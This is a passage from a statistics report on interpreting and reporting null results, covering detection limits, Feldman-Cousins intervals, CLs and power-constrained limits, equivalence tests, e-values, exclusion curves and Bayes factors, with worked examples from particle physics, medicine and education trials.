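Kashyap, van Dyk and colleagues (2010), in *On Computing Upper Limits to Source Intensities*, work through such a case from X-ray astronomy. A detector counts photons from a patch of sky that may contain a faint source. A neighbouring region 400 times larger, with no known sources, gives 800 counts, so the patch should give about 2 counts from background alone, but it gives 3. From these data, Kashyap and colleagues calculate a 99.7% interval of 0 to 8.3 counts for the source's intensity.

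They then ask how bright a source would have to be for the procedure to detect it. They allow a false-alarm probability of 0.003 and state that a detection takes at least 7 counts, but by their own definition it takes 8. With an average of 2 background counts, the probability of 7 or more is 0.0045, which exceeds 0.003, and the probability of 8 or more is 0.0011. The slip may have occurred because their definition requires the count to be strictly greater than the threshold, which is 7.

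Their published limit of 5.7 counts from the source at 50% power is correct for a detection threshold of 8 counts. The patch gives 8 or more counts half the time when its average is 7.7, and 2 of those 7.7 are background. If 7 counts had been enough for a detection, the limit would have been 4.7.

The table compares this limit with ordinary one-sided 95% upper bounds for several possible counts.

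| Counts observed | 95% upper bound on the source | Detection limit, 50% power | Detection limit, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 11.1 |

The bound varies elevenfold among results that all count as non-detections, while the detection limit does not depend on the observed result. For 3 counts, the bound happens to be close to the detection limit at 50% power.

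Astronomers traditionally quote the detection limit at 50% power, a weak standard because half of all sources that bright would be missed. Researchers in other fields more often use 80% or 90%. At 80% power, the limit here is 8.2 counts. A detection limit therefore means little unless the report also gives the power and the false-alarm probability, as Kashyap and colleagues recommend.

The same calculation works for any procedure with a detection threshold. Where no formula exists, the researcher can simulate the experiment at a range of effect sizes and find the smallest one at which the result crosses the threshold often enough. If the background is uncertain, Kashyap and colleagues suggest using a high but plausible value, such as its 95th percentile, which makes the limit conservative.

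The term "upper limit" has more than one meaning. Kashyap and colleagues use it for the detection limit, but they found that astronomers use it in several senses, in roughly two papers a day. Particle physicists generally use it for the upper bound, as Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2011) point out in *Power-Constrained Limits*. Confusing the detection limit with the upper bound matters because they can be far apart. In Kashyap and colleagues' examples, the chance of detecting a source as bright as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval could be as low as 20% or close to 100%.

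They also warn against publishing an interval only when there is a detection. A faint source is detected mainly when chance makes it look bright, so the published intervals tend to lie too high. In extreme cases, fewer than 25% of nominal 95% intervals published this way contain the true value.

### Intervals that allow for a null result

Subtracting the expected background from the count can give a negative upper bound on a signal that can't be negative. Gómez-Cadenas, Martín-Albo and colleagues (2010), in *Sense and sensitivity of double beta decay experiments*, give the example of an experiment with 5 expected background events. If it records 5 events in total, the 95% upper bound on the signal is 5.5 events, but if it records 1, the bound is −0.25, and if it records none, the bound is −2. The method guarantees only that no more than 5% of its bounds are too low, and a researcher who gets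 a negative bound knows it is one of those.

Feldman and Cousins (1998), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, avoid the problem by changing how the interval is built. In the general method, due to Jerzy Neyman, the researcher takes each possible signal and lists outcomes that together have at least a 90% probability (for a 90% interval) if that signal is real. After the experiment, the interval consists of every signal whose list includes the observed outcome. Intervals built this way contain the true signal at least 90% of the time, whichever outcomes go on the lists, provided that the researcher chooses them without looking at the data.

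An ordinary upper bound comes from leaving the lowest counts off each list. Feldman and Cousins instead rank the counts by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a count under the signal in question divided by its probability under the possible signal that fits it best. Suppose the expected background is 3 and the signal in question is 0.5. A count of zero has a probability of only 0.030, but even the best-fitting signal, which is no signal, raises that only to 0.050. The ratio is 0.61, which ranks zero sixth, after 4, 3, 2, 5 and 1. Adding the next count, 6, brings the total probability to 93%, so the list for this signal runs from 0 to 6.

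The ordinary list for a signal of 0.5 leaves out a count of zero, so an experiment that recorded no events would rule out that signal. It would also rule out every other signal, including zero signal, which leaves an empty interval. Feldman and Cousins's ranking gives the same experiment an interval from 0 to 1.08.

Their intervals also solve a problem that arises when researchers choose the type of interval after seeing the result. Feldman and Cousins imagine a physicist who quotes a 90% upper bound if the estimate is below 3 standard errors and a two-sided 90% interval if it is above. Suppose the true signal is 2 standard errors. The upper bound will be too low if the estimate is below 0.72, which happens 10% of the time. The two-sided interval will be too high if the estimate is above 3.64, which happens another 5% of the time. So the physicist's "90%" intervals contain the truth only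 85% of the time, although either type would contain it 90% of the time if the physicist used it regardless of the result.

Feldman and Cousins's method removes the need to switch between an upper bound and a two-sided interval. The lower end of its interval is zero when the count is small and rises above zero when the count is large enough. However, the method gives looser bounds for null results. An estimate of exactly zero gives a 90% upper bound of 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.28. A researcher who committed in advance to reporting an upper bound whatever the result could still use 1.28.

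### The expected bound

The new intervals are never empty, but an experiment with more expected background can still get a tighter bound if that background happens not to appear. Suppose one experiment expects no background, another expects 3 background events, and neither observes any events. Feldman and Cousins's 90% bound is 2.44 events for the first experiment and 1.08 for the second.

Feldman and Cousins defend the calculation but accept that the result bothers people. The experiment with expected background gets the tighter upper bound because observing no events is less probable when background is expected. Readers who object are treating the bound as a probability statement about the signal, which would require a prior. With a uniform prior, the 90% upper bound after observing no events is 2.3 regardless of the expected background.

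Feldman and Cousins recommend publishing the expected bound alongside the observed one. The expected bound, which physicists often call the sensitivity, is the average upper bound that repeated runs of the same experiment would give if there were no effect. In their example, an experiment expects 3.5 background events and observes 2. Its 90% upper bound is 2.7 events, but its expected bound is 4.6. A shortfall at least this large happens about one time in three when there is no signal, so it doesn't imply a mistake, but a reader who knows only the 2.7 will overrate the experiment. In the comparison of clean and contaminated detectors, the expected bounds are 2.44 for the clean detector and 4.42 for the contaminated one, so the better detector no longer looks worse.

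To calculate the expected bound, the researcher works out the bound for every possible count, multiplies each bound by the probability of that count when there is no effect, and adds up the results. Gómez-Cadenas and colleagues do this for a proposed search for a very rare form of radioactive decay, using 100 kilograms of germanium over ten years, with 5 expected background events. Counts of 5, 4 and 3 would give 90% bounds of 4.99, 3.66 and 2.78, and have probabilities of 17.5%, 17.5% and 14%. Averaging over all possible counts gives an expected bound of 5.17. Some proposals instead use the bound for a count equal to the expected background, here 4.99, but Gómez-Cadenas and colleagues found that this makes an experiment look slightly better than it is.

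If an estimate is normally distributed and there is no effect, the average estimate is zero, so the expected one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors. In the small tutoring trial, that is 3.3 points. Chance made the observed bound slightly looser, at 3.8 points.

The expected bound can be calculated without data from the experiment itself, so it is also useful for design. *Contributions to the 32nd International Cosmic Ray Conference (ICRC 2011)* (2011), a collection of papers from the ANTARES neutrino telescope, describes how physicists chose the size of the area of sky to search around each candidate source. They simulated a million sets of background data, calculated the average upper bound for each search size, and chose 4.9 degrees because it gave the lowest average. If they had instead chosen the size that gave the lowest bound on the real data, they would have favored sizes whose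 bounds were low by chance.

Researchers can also use the expected bound to judge when collecting more data is worthwhile. Without background, ten times as much data lowers the bound on an event's rate tenfold. Gómez-Cadenas and colleagues show that when background is large and grows in proportion to the data, the bound on the number of signal events rises with the square root of the background. Ten times as much data then lowers the bound on the rate only about threefold.

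A bound far below the expected one may also mean that the researcher has overestimated the background. In their tables, Feldman and Cousins mark the entries for counts so low that, even with no signal, counts that low would occur less than 1% of the time, and they advise particular caution with these entries. They also recommend publishing the observed count, the expected background and the factor that converts events into the quantity of interest, so that others can calculate bounds by whichever method they prefer. Where the bound depends on an unknown such as a particle's mass, physicists can plot the observed and expected bounds against it.

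### Methods that limit lucky bounds

Some physicists prefer to change the bound itself to avoid what Cowan and colleagues call spurious exclusion. A 95% method allows a 5% error rate, so it will reject an effect about 5% of the time even when the effect is far too small for the experiment to detect. Someone testing for thousands of hypothetical particles will therefore "rule out" many that the detector could not have detected.

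The CLs method, which physicists developed during searches for the Higgs boson in the 1990s, takes the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one if the effect is real and divides it by the same probability if there is no effect. It rejects the effect only if this ratio is below 0.05 for a 95% bound, or 0.10 for a 90% bound. When the experiment can't distinguish the effect from nothing, the two probabilities are almost equal, so the ratio is close to 1 and the method doesn't reject the effect. For 2 observed events and an expected background of 3.5, the 90% CLs bound is 3.4 events, compared with 2.7 for Feldman and Cousins's method. For no observed events, the CLs bound is 2.3 whatever the background. The drawback is that the bounds are too low less often than the stated error rate, by an amount that varies with the size of the effect and that researchers seldom report.

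Cowan and colleagues propose a power-constrained limit instead. They calculate the ordinary bound but report a floor whenever the bound falls below it. The floor is the smallest effect that the experiment would have had a reasonable chance of excluding if there were no effect. They set that chance at 16%, which puts the floor at 0.64 standard errors for a normally distributed estimate. The floor then replaces the bound only when the bound is more than one standard deviation below its median. They consider 50% "too extreme" because the floor would replace half of all bounds obtained when there is no effect.

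*Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (2011) reports that the method's proponents and ATLAS, one of the large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, soon reconsidered that judgement and adopted a minimum power of 50%. With that minimum, no experiment can quote a bound better than its own median expected bound. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) also recommends a power constraint, while noting that physicists at the collider had settled on CLs.

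For most null results, publishing the observed and expected bounds side by side seems better. This keeps the observed bound at its stated confidence level and shows the reader how much luck contributed to it. A constraint makes more sense when readers will copy only one number into a table.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

Researchers who find no significant effect often calculate their study's power afterward to try to show that it was sensitive. This calculation is useless if they take the effect size from their own data. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment. At least two of those journals asked authors for one.

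"Observed power" is the probability of a significant result if the true effect equals the estimate. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, it is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − z, where z is the estimate divided by its standard error. Observed power and the p-value both depend only on z, so observed power is the p-value on another scale. In this test, a result exactly at the threshold has an observed power of 50% and every non-significant result has less, so a non-significant result can never have high observed power.

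Observed power conveys little information. It is 8% in both tutoring trials, because each estimate is a quarter of its standard error, yet only the large trial rules out a benefit of 1 point.

Hoenig and Heisey also criticise a more tempting calculation, in which the researcher finds the effect that the study had, say, 95% power to detect and treats it as an upper bound. In their example, the estimate is 1.4 and the standard error is 1. The study had 95% power to detect an effect of 3.29, and the 95% upper bound is 3.04. The mistake is harmless here because the detection limit at 95% power is never below the bound from a null result. At the more usual 80% power, however, the limit is 2.49, so a researcher who presented it as a bound would wrongly rule out effects between 2.49 and 3.04, which are consistent with the data.

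They go further and argue that power calculations add nothing once the researcher has a confidence interval. One of their reasons is a paradox. Suppose a second study also gives an estimate of 1.4 but has a standard error of 2. The first study has the smaller detection limit, so people who reason from power would say it supports no effect more strongly. But its p-value is 0.08 and the second study's is 0.24, so the first study is less compatible with no effect.

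The paradox disappears if we stop asking which study better supports "no effect". The first study gives stronger evidence against zero and also against large effects, since its upper bound is 3.04 and the second study's is 4.69. The interval shows both, so Hoenig and Heisey are right that someone who wants to know the size of this effect should use it.

Kashyap and colleagues also advise reporting the detection limit, which is compatible with this because it serves a different purpose. A reader may want to know whether to repeat the procedure, how it compares with another, or what a bare "not detected" in a catalogue implies. Readers can't answer these questions from the interval for one run without information about the procedure.

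A researcher can legitimately calculate a detection limit before or after collecting the data, as long as the threshold and the power are chosen independently of the data. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) cites a warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues that the criticism of observed power doesn't apply to every power analysis done after data collection. The researcher can use the observed scatter to estimate the standard error but shouldn't treat the observed effect as the true effect.

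### Positive controls

All these calculations hold only if the procedure responds to the effect when it is present. In the attendance trial described earlier, the schools defined "on time" so loosely that their records couldn't have shown an improvement, and the standard error would not have revealed this. A positive control, which is a run on a case already known to have the effect, can reveal such a problem. In tests of AI models, that case is a model known to have the capability. If the procedure doesn't detect the effect there, its failure to detect one elsewhere is little evidence that the effect is absent.

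Several positive controls allow the researcher to correct the bound. The detection efficiency, ε, is the share of real effects that the procedure registers. Suppose a hospital gives a new contrast agent to 100 patients and finds no serious reactions in its records. Some patients may have fallen ill at home and told no one. If the records capture only 30% of serious reactions, a reaction that occurs with probability p enters them with probability εp. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − εp)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives

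p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / ε

For 0 of 100, the upper bound on the rate of recorded reactions is 2.95%. Dividing by 0.3, the fraction of reactions that are recorded, gives an upper bound of 9.8% on the real rate, which is the one patients care about. The detection limit rises by the same factor, because the real rate must now be higher to produce at least one record 95% of the time.

Gómez-Cadenas and colleagues apply the same correction when comparing decay experiments, where the bound on the decay rate is inversely proportional to the efficiency. They give an efficiency of 30% for the xenon detector NEXT and 80% for the germanium detector GERDA. NEXT's designers accept the lower efficiency in return for less background. In the more cautious of two scenarios, NEXT's expected background is a fiftieth of GERDA's for the same mass, time and energy range. A procedure that misses most real effects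 can therefore still give a good bound if the researcher knows what fraction it misses.

The efficiency is an estimate too. Suppose the hospital got its 30% by checking 20 patients known to have had a serious reaction and finding 6 of them in the records. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound for 6 of 20 is about 14%. Dividing 2.95% by 14% gives an upper bound of about 21%, more than twice the bound from treating the 30% as exact.

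Because the 21% combines two 95% bounds, its joint confidence is 90%. To restore 95%, the hospital can apply Bonferroni's correction and allow each bound a 2.5% chance of error. The upper bound on recorded reactions then rises to 3.6%, the lower bound on the efficiency falls to about 12%, and the combined bound rises from 21% to about 30%.

Adding controls may be the cheapest way to improve such a bound. If 30 of 100 controls had registered, the lower bound on the efficiency would be about 22% and the upper bound on the reaction rate about 13%, again with 90% joint confidence. Even perfect controls leave some uncertainty. If all 20 controls had registered, the lower bound on the efficiency would be 86%, and the upper bound on the reaction rate would be 3.4% instead of 2.95%.

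The correction is accurate only to the extent that the controls resemble the cases the researcher might be missing. For example, patients known to have had a reaction may be the ones who became ill enough to return to hospital, and their reactions are more likely to be in the records. An efficiency measured on them would be too high, and the corrected bound too low. Efficiency usually also depends on the size of the effect, so controls with obvious effects reveal little about the efficiency for faint ones. The most useful controls have effects about as large as the smallest effect the researcher hopes to rule out.

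If none of the 20 controls had registered, the lower bound on the efficiency would be zero. The hospital's record of no reactions would then put no upper bound on the reaction rate.

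## Judging the bound with and without an agreed threshold

Whether an upper bound of 3.8 points on the benefit of tutoring is reassuring depends on how large a benefit would matter. If the people who will use the result agree before the trial on the smallest benefit that would matter, they can test the result against that threshold. Otherwise, the report has to serve readers who have different thresholds in mind, or none.

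### Where a threshold can come from

The smallest effect of concern is the smallest effect that would change the decision at hand, set before anyone sees the data. The most direct way to set it is from costs. If the school system could spend its tutoring money on smaller classes instead, and expects those to add 3 points, then tutoring is worth buying only if it adds at least 3 points.

A theory of how the effect works can also supply the threshold. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's online statistics textbook, describes a study of the idea that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle to signal health to men. Burriss and colleagues measured 22 women and found that their skin did redden, but by less than the naked eye can detect. The limit of human eyesight served as the threshold because men could not have responded to a change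 they couldn't see. A model of harm can also set a threshold, such as the dose at which a chemical starts to damage the liver. AI developers attempt something similar when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Doctors can set a threshold by asking patients. In Harms and Lakens's hypothetical meditation trial, the threshold is an improvement of 9 millimetres on the 100-millimetre pain scale, because that is about where people with back pain start to report feeling "slightly better".

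When the aim is to check an earlier finding, the threshold can be the smallest effect that the earlier study had a reasonable chance of detecting. *Small telescopes* (2015) introduced this approach. In *Accepting the Null*, Simonsohn (2015) imagines a study with 50 people per group which finds that people can feel the future. A repeat with 125 per group gives an estimate of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval reaching up to 0.2. An effect of 0.2 would be remarkable, but the original study had less than an 18% chance of detecting it. Simonsohn sets the threshold at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 0.3 standard deviations. The repeat rules out an effect that large, so the original finding probably didn't reflect a real effect.

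This threshold suits the question of whether to believe the earlier study, but it is a poor guide to whether an effect matters, because a smaller original study gives a more lenient threshold. With 10 people per group instead of 50, the threshold would have been about 0.7. Simonsohn also describes a hypothetical repeat with 5,000 participants that finds an effect of 0.1, clearly different from zero. His method still accepts the null because the original study, with 40 participants, couldn't have detected an effect that small. Accepting the null for that reason would not justify concluding that a drug doesn't cause deaths.

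### The equivalence test

An equivalence test checks whether the effect lies inside a margin fixed in advance, usually the smallest effect of concern in either direction. The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests. For an estimate x with standard error s and a margin of Δ, the researcher calculates how far the estimate lies from each edge:

(x + Δ)/s and (Δ − x)/s

The result passes at the 5% level if both numbers exceed 1.645. In the small tutoring trial, the estimate is 0.5 and the standard error is 2. With a margin of 5 points, the numbers are 2.75 and 2.25, so the trial passes. With a margin of 3 points, they are 1.75 and 1.25, so it fails. The data are still consistent with a benefit of 3 points or more.

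A quicker way to run the test is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, here −2.8 to 3.8, fits inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the true effect can't be both above 5 and below −5, so only one of the two tests can wrongly pass, and the procedure's error rate is at most 5%. The same reasoning lowers this trial's earlier limit, based on the 95% interval, from 4.4 to 3.8 points in either direction, still with 95% confidence.

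Failing the test doesn't show that the effect is large. The small trial could never have passed with a margin of 3, since even an estimate of zero would have given an interval from −3.3 to 3.3. With a margin of 5, it had a 61% chance of passing if tutoring does nothing. For a 90% chance with a margin of 3, the school system would need a standard error of about 0.9, which takes nearly five times as many pupils, and more still if tutoring has a small real effect. In the textbook chapter's calculation, a margin of half a standard deviation requires 88 people per group for a 90% chance of passing if the true effect is zero, and 109 if it is a tenth of a standard deviation.

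A result can also pass the equivalence test and be statistically significant. In another example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, researchers tire people out by having them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this doesn't change their mood by more than half a point on a rating scale. Mood is 0.32 points lower in the tired group. With 15 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, which includes zero but extends below −0.5, so the study is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, which is good evidence that carrying boxes lowers mood, but by less than half a point.

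In the meditation trial, the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold. At the trial's significance level of 1%, the matching 98% interval runs from about 4.6 millimetres less pain to 0.8 millimetres more. This is well inside the margin of 9 millimetres, so Harms and Lakens conclude that any effect is too small to be clinically meaningful. When planning the trial's size, however, they set the smallest worthwhile benefit at 0.3 standard deviations, on the advice of hypothetical experts. Given the scatter in their data, that is about 4.5 millimetres, and the interval extends just past it, so the trial can't rule out a benefit of that size. Both thresholds are defensible, because 9 millimetres is a change that one patient can feel, whereas an average benefit of 4.5 could include many patients who gained more than 9.

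### Margins chosen after the data

Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, consider a researcher who looks at the 90% interval and then sets the margin just outside it. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the researcher picks 0.51. Every study passes this test whatever the true effect, so passing provides no evidence.

The problem is choosing the margin based on the data, and Campbell and Gustafson stress that a margin chosen late can still be valid if it comes from another source. They cite a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza, whose sponsor tried and failed to show that it was better than an existing treatment and had set no margin for showing that it was no worse. A statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the standard margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a measure of long-term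 blood sugar. The upper end of the 95% interval was 0.3, and the agency accepted the claim that Afrezza was no worse.

A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide. Two trials compared the blood thinner ximelagatran with warfarin, the established drug, after the researchers had set a margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. Ximelagatran met that margin in both trials, but the FDA's advisers judged it too generous. The agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that someone with no stake in the result set the margin, since researchers who want to publish a finding of equivalence have a reason to make it wide.

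European regulators let researchers narrow their limits after seeing the results, but not widen them. In the regulators' example, a trial compares how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream from two formulations. The researchers set limits of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio, and the 90% interval turns out to be 0.90 to 1.15. They may claim the narrower range, but if the interval had been 0.75 to 1.20, they could not have widened the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson worry that allowing narrower claims rewards anyone who starts with the widest possible margin and shrinks it later. The worry seems misplaced if the researchers only report the interval, which is valid whatever margin they started with. But they would be wrong to present the narrower range as a test that the drug had passed.

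### Reporting the bound itself

When nobody can defend a threshold, the researcher can report the bound and leave the comparison to readers. In the tutoring trial, 3.8 points is the smallest margin that would have passed an equivalence test. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should generally report this smallest margin instead of a test result.

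They trace the idea to the statistician Wilfred Westlake in the 1970s. Later statisticians and drug regulators preferred a fixed margin, and even those who still calculated the smallest margin a trial would pass treated it as a description of the data. Ng objects that an identical second trial would pass with the first trial's margin only about half the time. Campbell and Gustafson object that a margin chosen this way always passes, although they also advise researchers without a margin to report the confidence interval.

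These objections apply to the claim that the trial "passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3.8 points", but not to the claim that the effect is below 3.8 points with 95% confidence. The method used to calculate the bound puts it above the true effect in at least 95% of trials. A second trial would give a higher bound about half the time, which is normal for an estimate with random error.

Koobs and Koning's main argument is about decisions. Suppose a regulator has to recommend how much of a food people should eat, and the food contains an unknown concentration of a harmful substance. For any recommendation, a higher concentration means more harm, so the regulator can calculate a worst case by assuming the concentration is at the bound. With 95% confidence, the recommendation it chooses will do no more harm than its worst case. A single test result is enough only if the harm depends solely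 on whether the concentration is above or below one threshold. Koobs and Koning suspect that such cases are rare, because people who faced one would have less trouble naming the threshold.

The researcher does have to fix the confidence level in advance. The tutoring trial gives an upper bound of 3.1 points at 90% confidence, 3.8 at 95% and 5.2 at 99%. Someone who wants to claim a benefit below 3 points could report the 89% bound because it is just under 3. If the true benefit is 3 points, everyone who chooses a level this way makes a false claim, whatever confidence level they report.

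Koobs and Koning's remedy is the e-value, a measure of evidence against a hypothesis that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It can therefore reach 20 no more than 5% of the time under a true hypothesis. Against the hypothesis that the benefit is at least d, one valid e-value is the likelihood of no effect divided by the likelihood of d. This is the likelihood ratio from the start of the report turned upside down. For the small tutoring trial, it gives:

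| Supposed benefit (points) | Data favour no effect by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 12 to 1 |
| 6 | 43 to 1 |
| 8 | 1,100 to 1 |

The ratio reaches 20 at 5.4 points, which gives a 95% bound that stays valid even if the reader chooses the level after looking at the data. Valid here means that the actual error rate divided by the stated one is at most 1 on average. Without this flexibility, the bound would be 3.8 points.

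The table is useful even to readers who don't want a bound. Someone whose theory predicts 5 points can see that the data count against it by 12 to 1, while someone who expected 2 points has learned very little. Readers can also multiply the ratios from independent trials, so a second trial with the same result would turn 4.5 to 1 against a 4-point benefit into 20 to 1.

### Two unknowns: exclusion curves

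Sometimes an effect depends on two unknown quantities and the experiment limits only a combination of them. Suppose tutoring helps some pupils and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is the share of pupils who benefit multiplied by the gain for each of them. An upper bound of 3.8 points on the average allows a gain of 3.8 points each if everyone benefits, 7.6 if half do and 38 if one in ten does. If fewer than 3.8% of pupils benefit, the trial sets no limit on their individual gains, because nobody can gain more than 100 points anyway. A graph of the largest gain the bound allows against the share who benefit is called an exclusion curve, and the trial rules out every pair of values above it.

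Feldman and Cousins developed their method of building intervals for a problem of this kind. Neutrinos are very light particles that come in several types, and physicists were looking for muon neutrinos that turn into electron neutrinos in flight. The probability that one does so is

P = sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L/E)

where L is the distance travelled in kilometres and E is the energy in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), both of which the physicists know. They don't know sin²(2θ), the strength of the mixing between types, which lies between 0 and 1. They also don't know Δm², the difference between the squares of two neutrino masses, in squared electronvolts (eV²). If no excess of electron neutrinos appears, the experiment bounds P, and the bound on the mixing then depends on the mass difference.

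Suppose an experiment with a distance of 0.8 kilometres and an energy of 20 GeV shows that fewer than one neutrino in a thousand changes type. Dividing 0.001 by the second factor in the formula gives these bounds:

| Mass difference Δm² (eV²) | Upper bound on the mixing, sin²(2θ) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.0042 |
| 31 | 0.0010 |

When the mass difference is small, the neutrinos reach the detector before many of them could have changed type, so even the strongest possible mixing is consistent with the null result. The bound also disappears near 62 eV², where neutrinos of this energy would have changed type and changed back by the time they arrived. In Feldman and Cousins's own example, the neutrinos have energies from 10 to 60 GeV and are created between 600 and 1,000 metres from the detector, so they would not all have changed back by the time they arrived.

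Drawing a curve that holds for both unknowns together takes more care than a single division. A common shortcut keeps every pair of values whose fit to the data is within a standard cutoff of the best fit. Feldman and Cousins found that, in their example, regions drawn this way at a nominal 90% confidence contained the true pair between 76% and 94% of the time, depending on its values. They instead simulated many experiments at each point on the graph to find the cutoff for that point. The expected bound can be plotted on the same graph. In their example, which contains no real effect, the observed curve is above the expected one at some mass differences and below it at others, by chance.

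A physicist whose theory predicts the mass difference can read the bound on the mixing from the graph. If the theory doesn't predict it, quoting the lowest point on the curve as "the" bound would be misleading, because that point applies to only one mass difference.

### Bayes factors

All these reports leave "no effect" and "some effect" unresolved. A Bayes factor compares them directly. It is the probability of the data under no effect divided by their average probability if there is an effect, with each effect size weighted by a prior. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

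√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[ −x²τ² / (2s²(s² + τ²)) ]

The table applies this to the small tutoring trial, with x = 0.5 and s = 2. The last column gives the value that the benefit has a 95% probability of being below, for someone who uses the same prior but puts no extra probability on an effect of exactly zero.

| Prior's standard deviation (points) | Bayes factor in favour of no effect | 95% Bayesian upper bound (points) |
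|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 97 | 3.8 |

As the prior widens, the evidence for no effect goes from negligible to overwhelming, even though the data stay the same. A wide prior puts most of its weight on large effects, which the trial rules out, so the alternative as a whole predicts the data badly. With a standard deviation of 200, about 62% of the prior's weight is on changes of more than 100 points, which are impossible on a test marked out of 100. Widening the prior further would increase the Bayes factor without limit.

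The bound in the last column hardly changes once the prior is wide, because the data determine where the remaining probability lies. Harms and Lakens also distinguish estimating an effect, where enough data soon outweigh the prior, from calculating a Bayes factor, where the prior matters much more.

A wide prior can even reverse the conclusion. If the estimate had been 5 points with the same standard error, the result would have been significant, with a two-sided p-value of 0.012. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the data would favour an effect by 3.4 to 1, but with a prior standard deviation of 200, they would favour no effect by 4.4 to 1.

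Simonsohn (2019) objects in a Data Colada blog post, *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors*, that a Bayes factor can count against a theory even when the theory's prediction comes true. In his example, an economist called Milton predicts that raising the minimum wage by $4 will increase unemployment by 1% to 10%. Unemployment goes up by 1%, and a Bayesian colleague tells him the result "supports the null".

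Suppose the estimate is a rise of 1 percentage point with a standard error of 1, and Milton's theory makes every rise from 1 to 10 points equally probable. The Bayes factor then favours no effect by 4.4 to 1, even though a rise of exactly 1 point fits the data 1.65 times as well as no rise. The theory does badly because most of its probability is on rises larger than the estimate. If Milton really thought a rise of 8 points was as likely as a rise of 1, this result is fair. If he meant only that the rise would be somewhere in the range, the Bayes factor tests a claim he didn't make. In Simonsohn's summary, users of Bayes factors must accept that they may reject an alternative that doesn't represent the theory they care about.

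The verdict also depends on precision. With a standard error of 0.4 instead of 1, the same calculation slightly favours Milton's theory. Simonsohn originally used a prediction of 1% to 6% and a rise of 1.5%. He changed the numbers after Zoltan Dienes, a psychologist who advocates Bayes factors, pointed out that with a sensible prior and a statistically significant rise, the result would have been inconclusive but leaned towards Milton's theory.

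The usual Bayesian reply is that the prior should come from a particular theory's predictions, not from a software default. For the meditation trial, Harms and Lakens based their prior on a review of psychological treatments for back pain, which suggested a benefit of about 0.62 standard deviations. The data favour no effect over that prediction by 2.95 to 1, which they consider too weak to settle anything. Yet, as noted earlier, the same data fit a benefit of 1.9 millimetres better than none. These results are compatible, because meditation could easily have a small benefit that is less than other treatments achieve. In *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses*, Dienes and McLatchie (2017) count it as an advantage of Bayes factors that the same data can support different theories to different degrees.

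That reply works when a theory predicts a range of sizes. When nobody knows how large the effect should be, the researcher can show the Bayes factor over a range of priors. In the tutoring trial, it favours no effect by more than 3 to 1 only if the prior's standard deviation is above about 5.8 points, and by more than 10 to 1 only if it is above about 20.5. To decide which of these priors is reasonable, readers have to judge how large an effect is plausible, which is what nobody could agree on. Simonsohn suggests asking how close to zero counts as no effect in any Bayesian test, since tests whose priors favour larger effects accept the null more easily.

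He gives an example from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. One original study had 99 participants and an enormous estimated effect of 2.14 standard deviations. The repeat had 14 participants and an estimate of 0.26. A Bayesian test with a prior based on the original study found strong support for no effect, because even an effect of 0.8 would have been surprisingly small under that prior. But the repeat's confidence interval extended to 1.14, so it didn't rule out effects that most psychologists would call very large.

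Bayesians who have a threshold can also use it, by checking whether the most credible 95% of effect sizes fall inside a "region of practical equivalence", the same kind of range as an equivalence margin. In the meditation trial, that interval runs from 4.24 millimetres less pain to 0.32 more, well inside the 9-millimetre margin. According to the textbook chapter, broad priors usually give a result very close to that of an equivalence test. *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests*, by Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, recommends both approaches for null results, although two of its five authors, Lakens and Dienes, usually defend different methods.

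A Bayes factor seems a poor headline result for a null finding with no predicted effect size. The bound changes little from one wide prior to another, and readers who have a prediction can calculate a Bayes factor from the estimate and its standard error.

### Priors after zero events

As with the contrast agent, a Bayesian bound after zero events depends heavily on the prior. Feldman and Cousins list three priors for μ, the average number of events in an experiment, each meant to express ignorance or to avoid favouring any value. The first gives equal weight to every value of μ, the second is proportional to 1/√μ, and the third is proportional to 1/μ, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range. After an experiment with no background and no events, the first prior gives the 90% upper bound of 2.3 events mentioned earlier, but the second gives 1.35.

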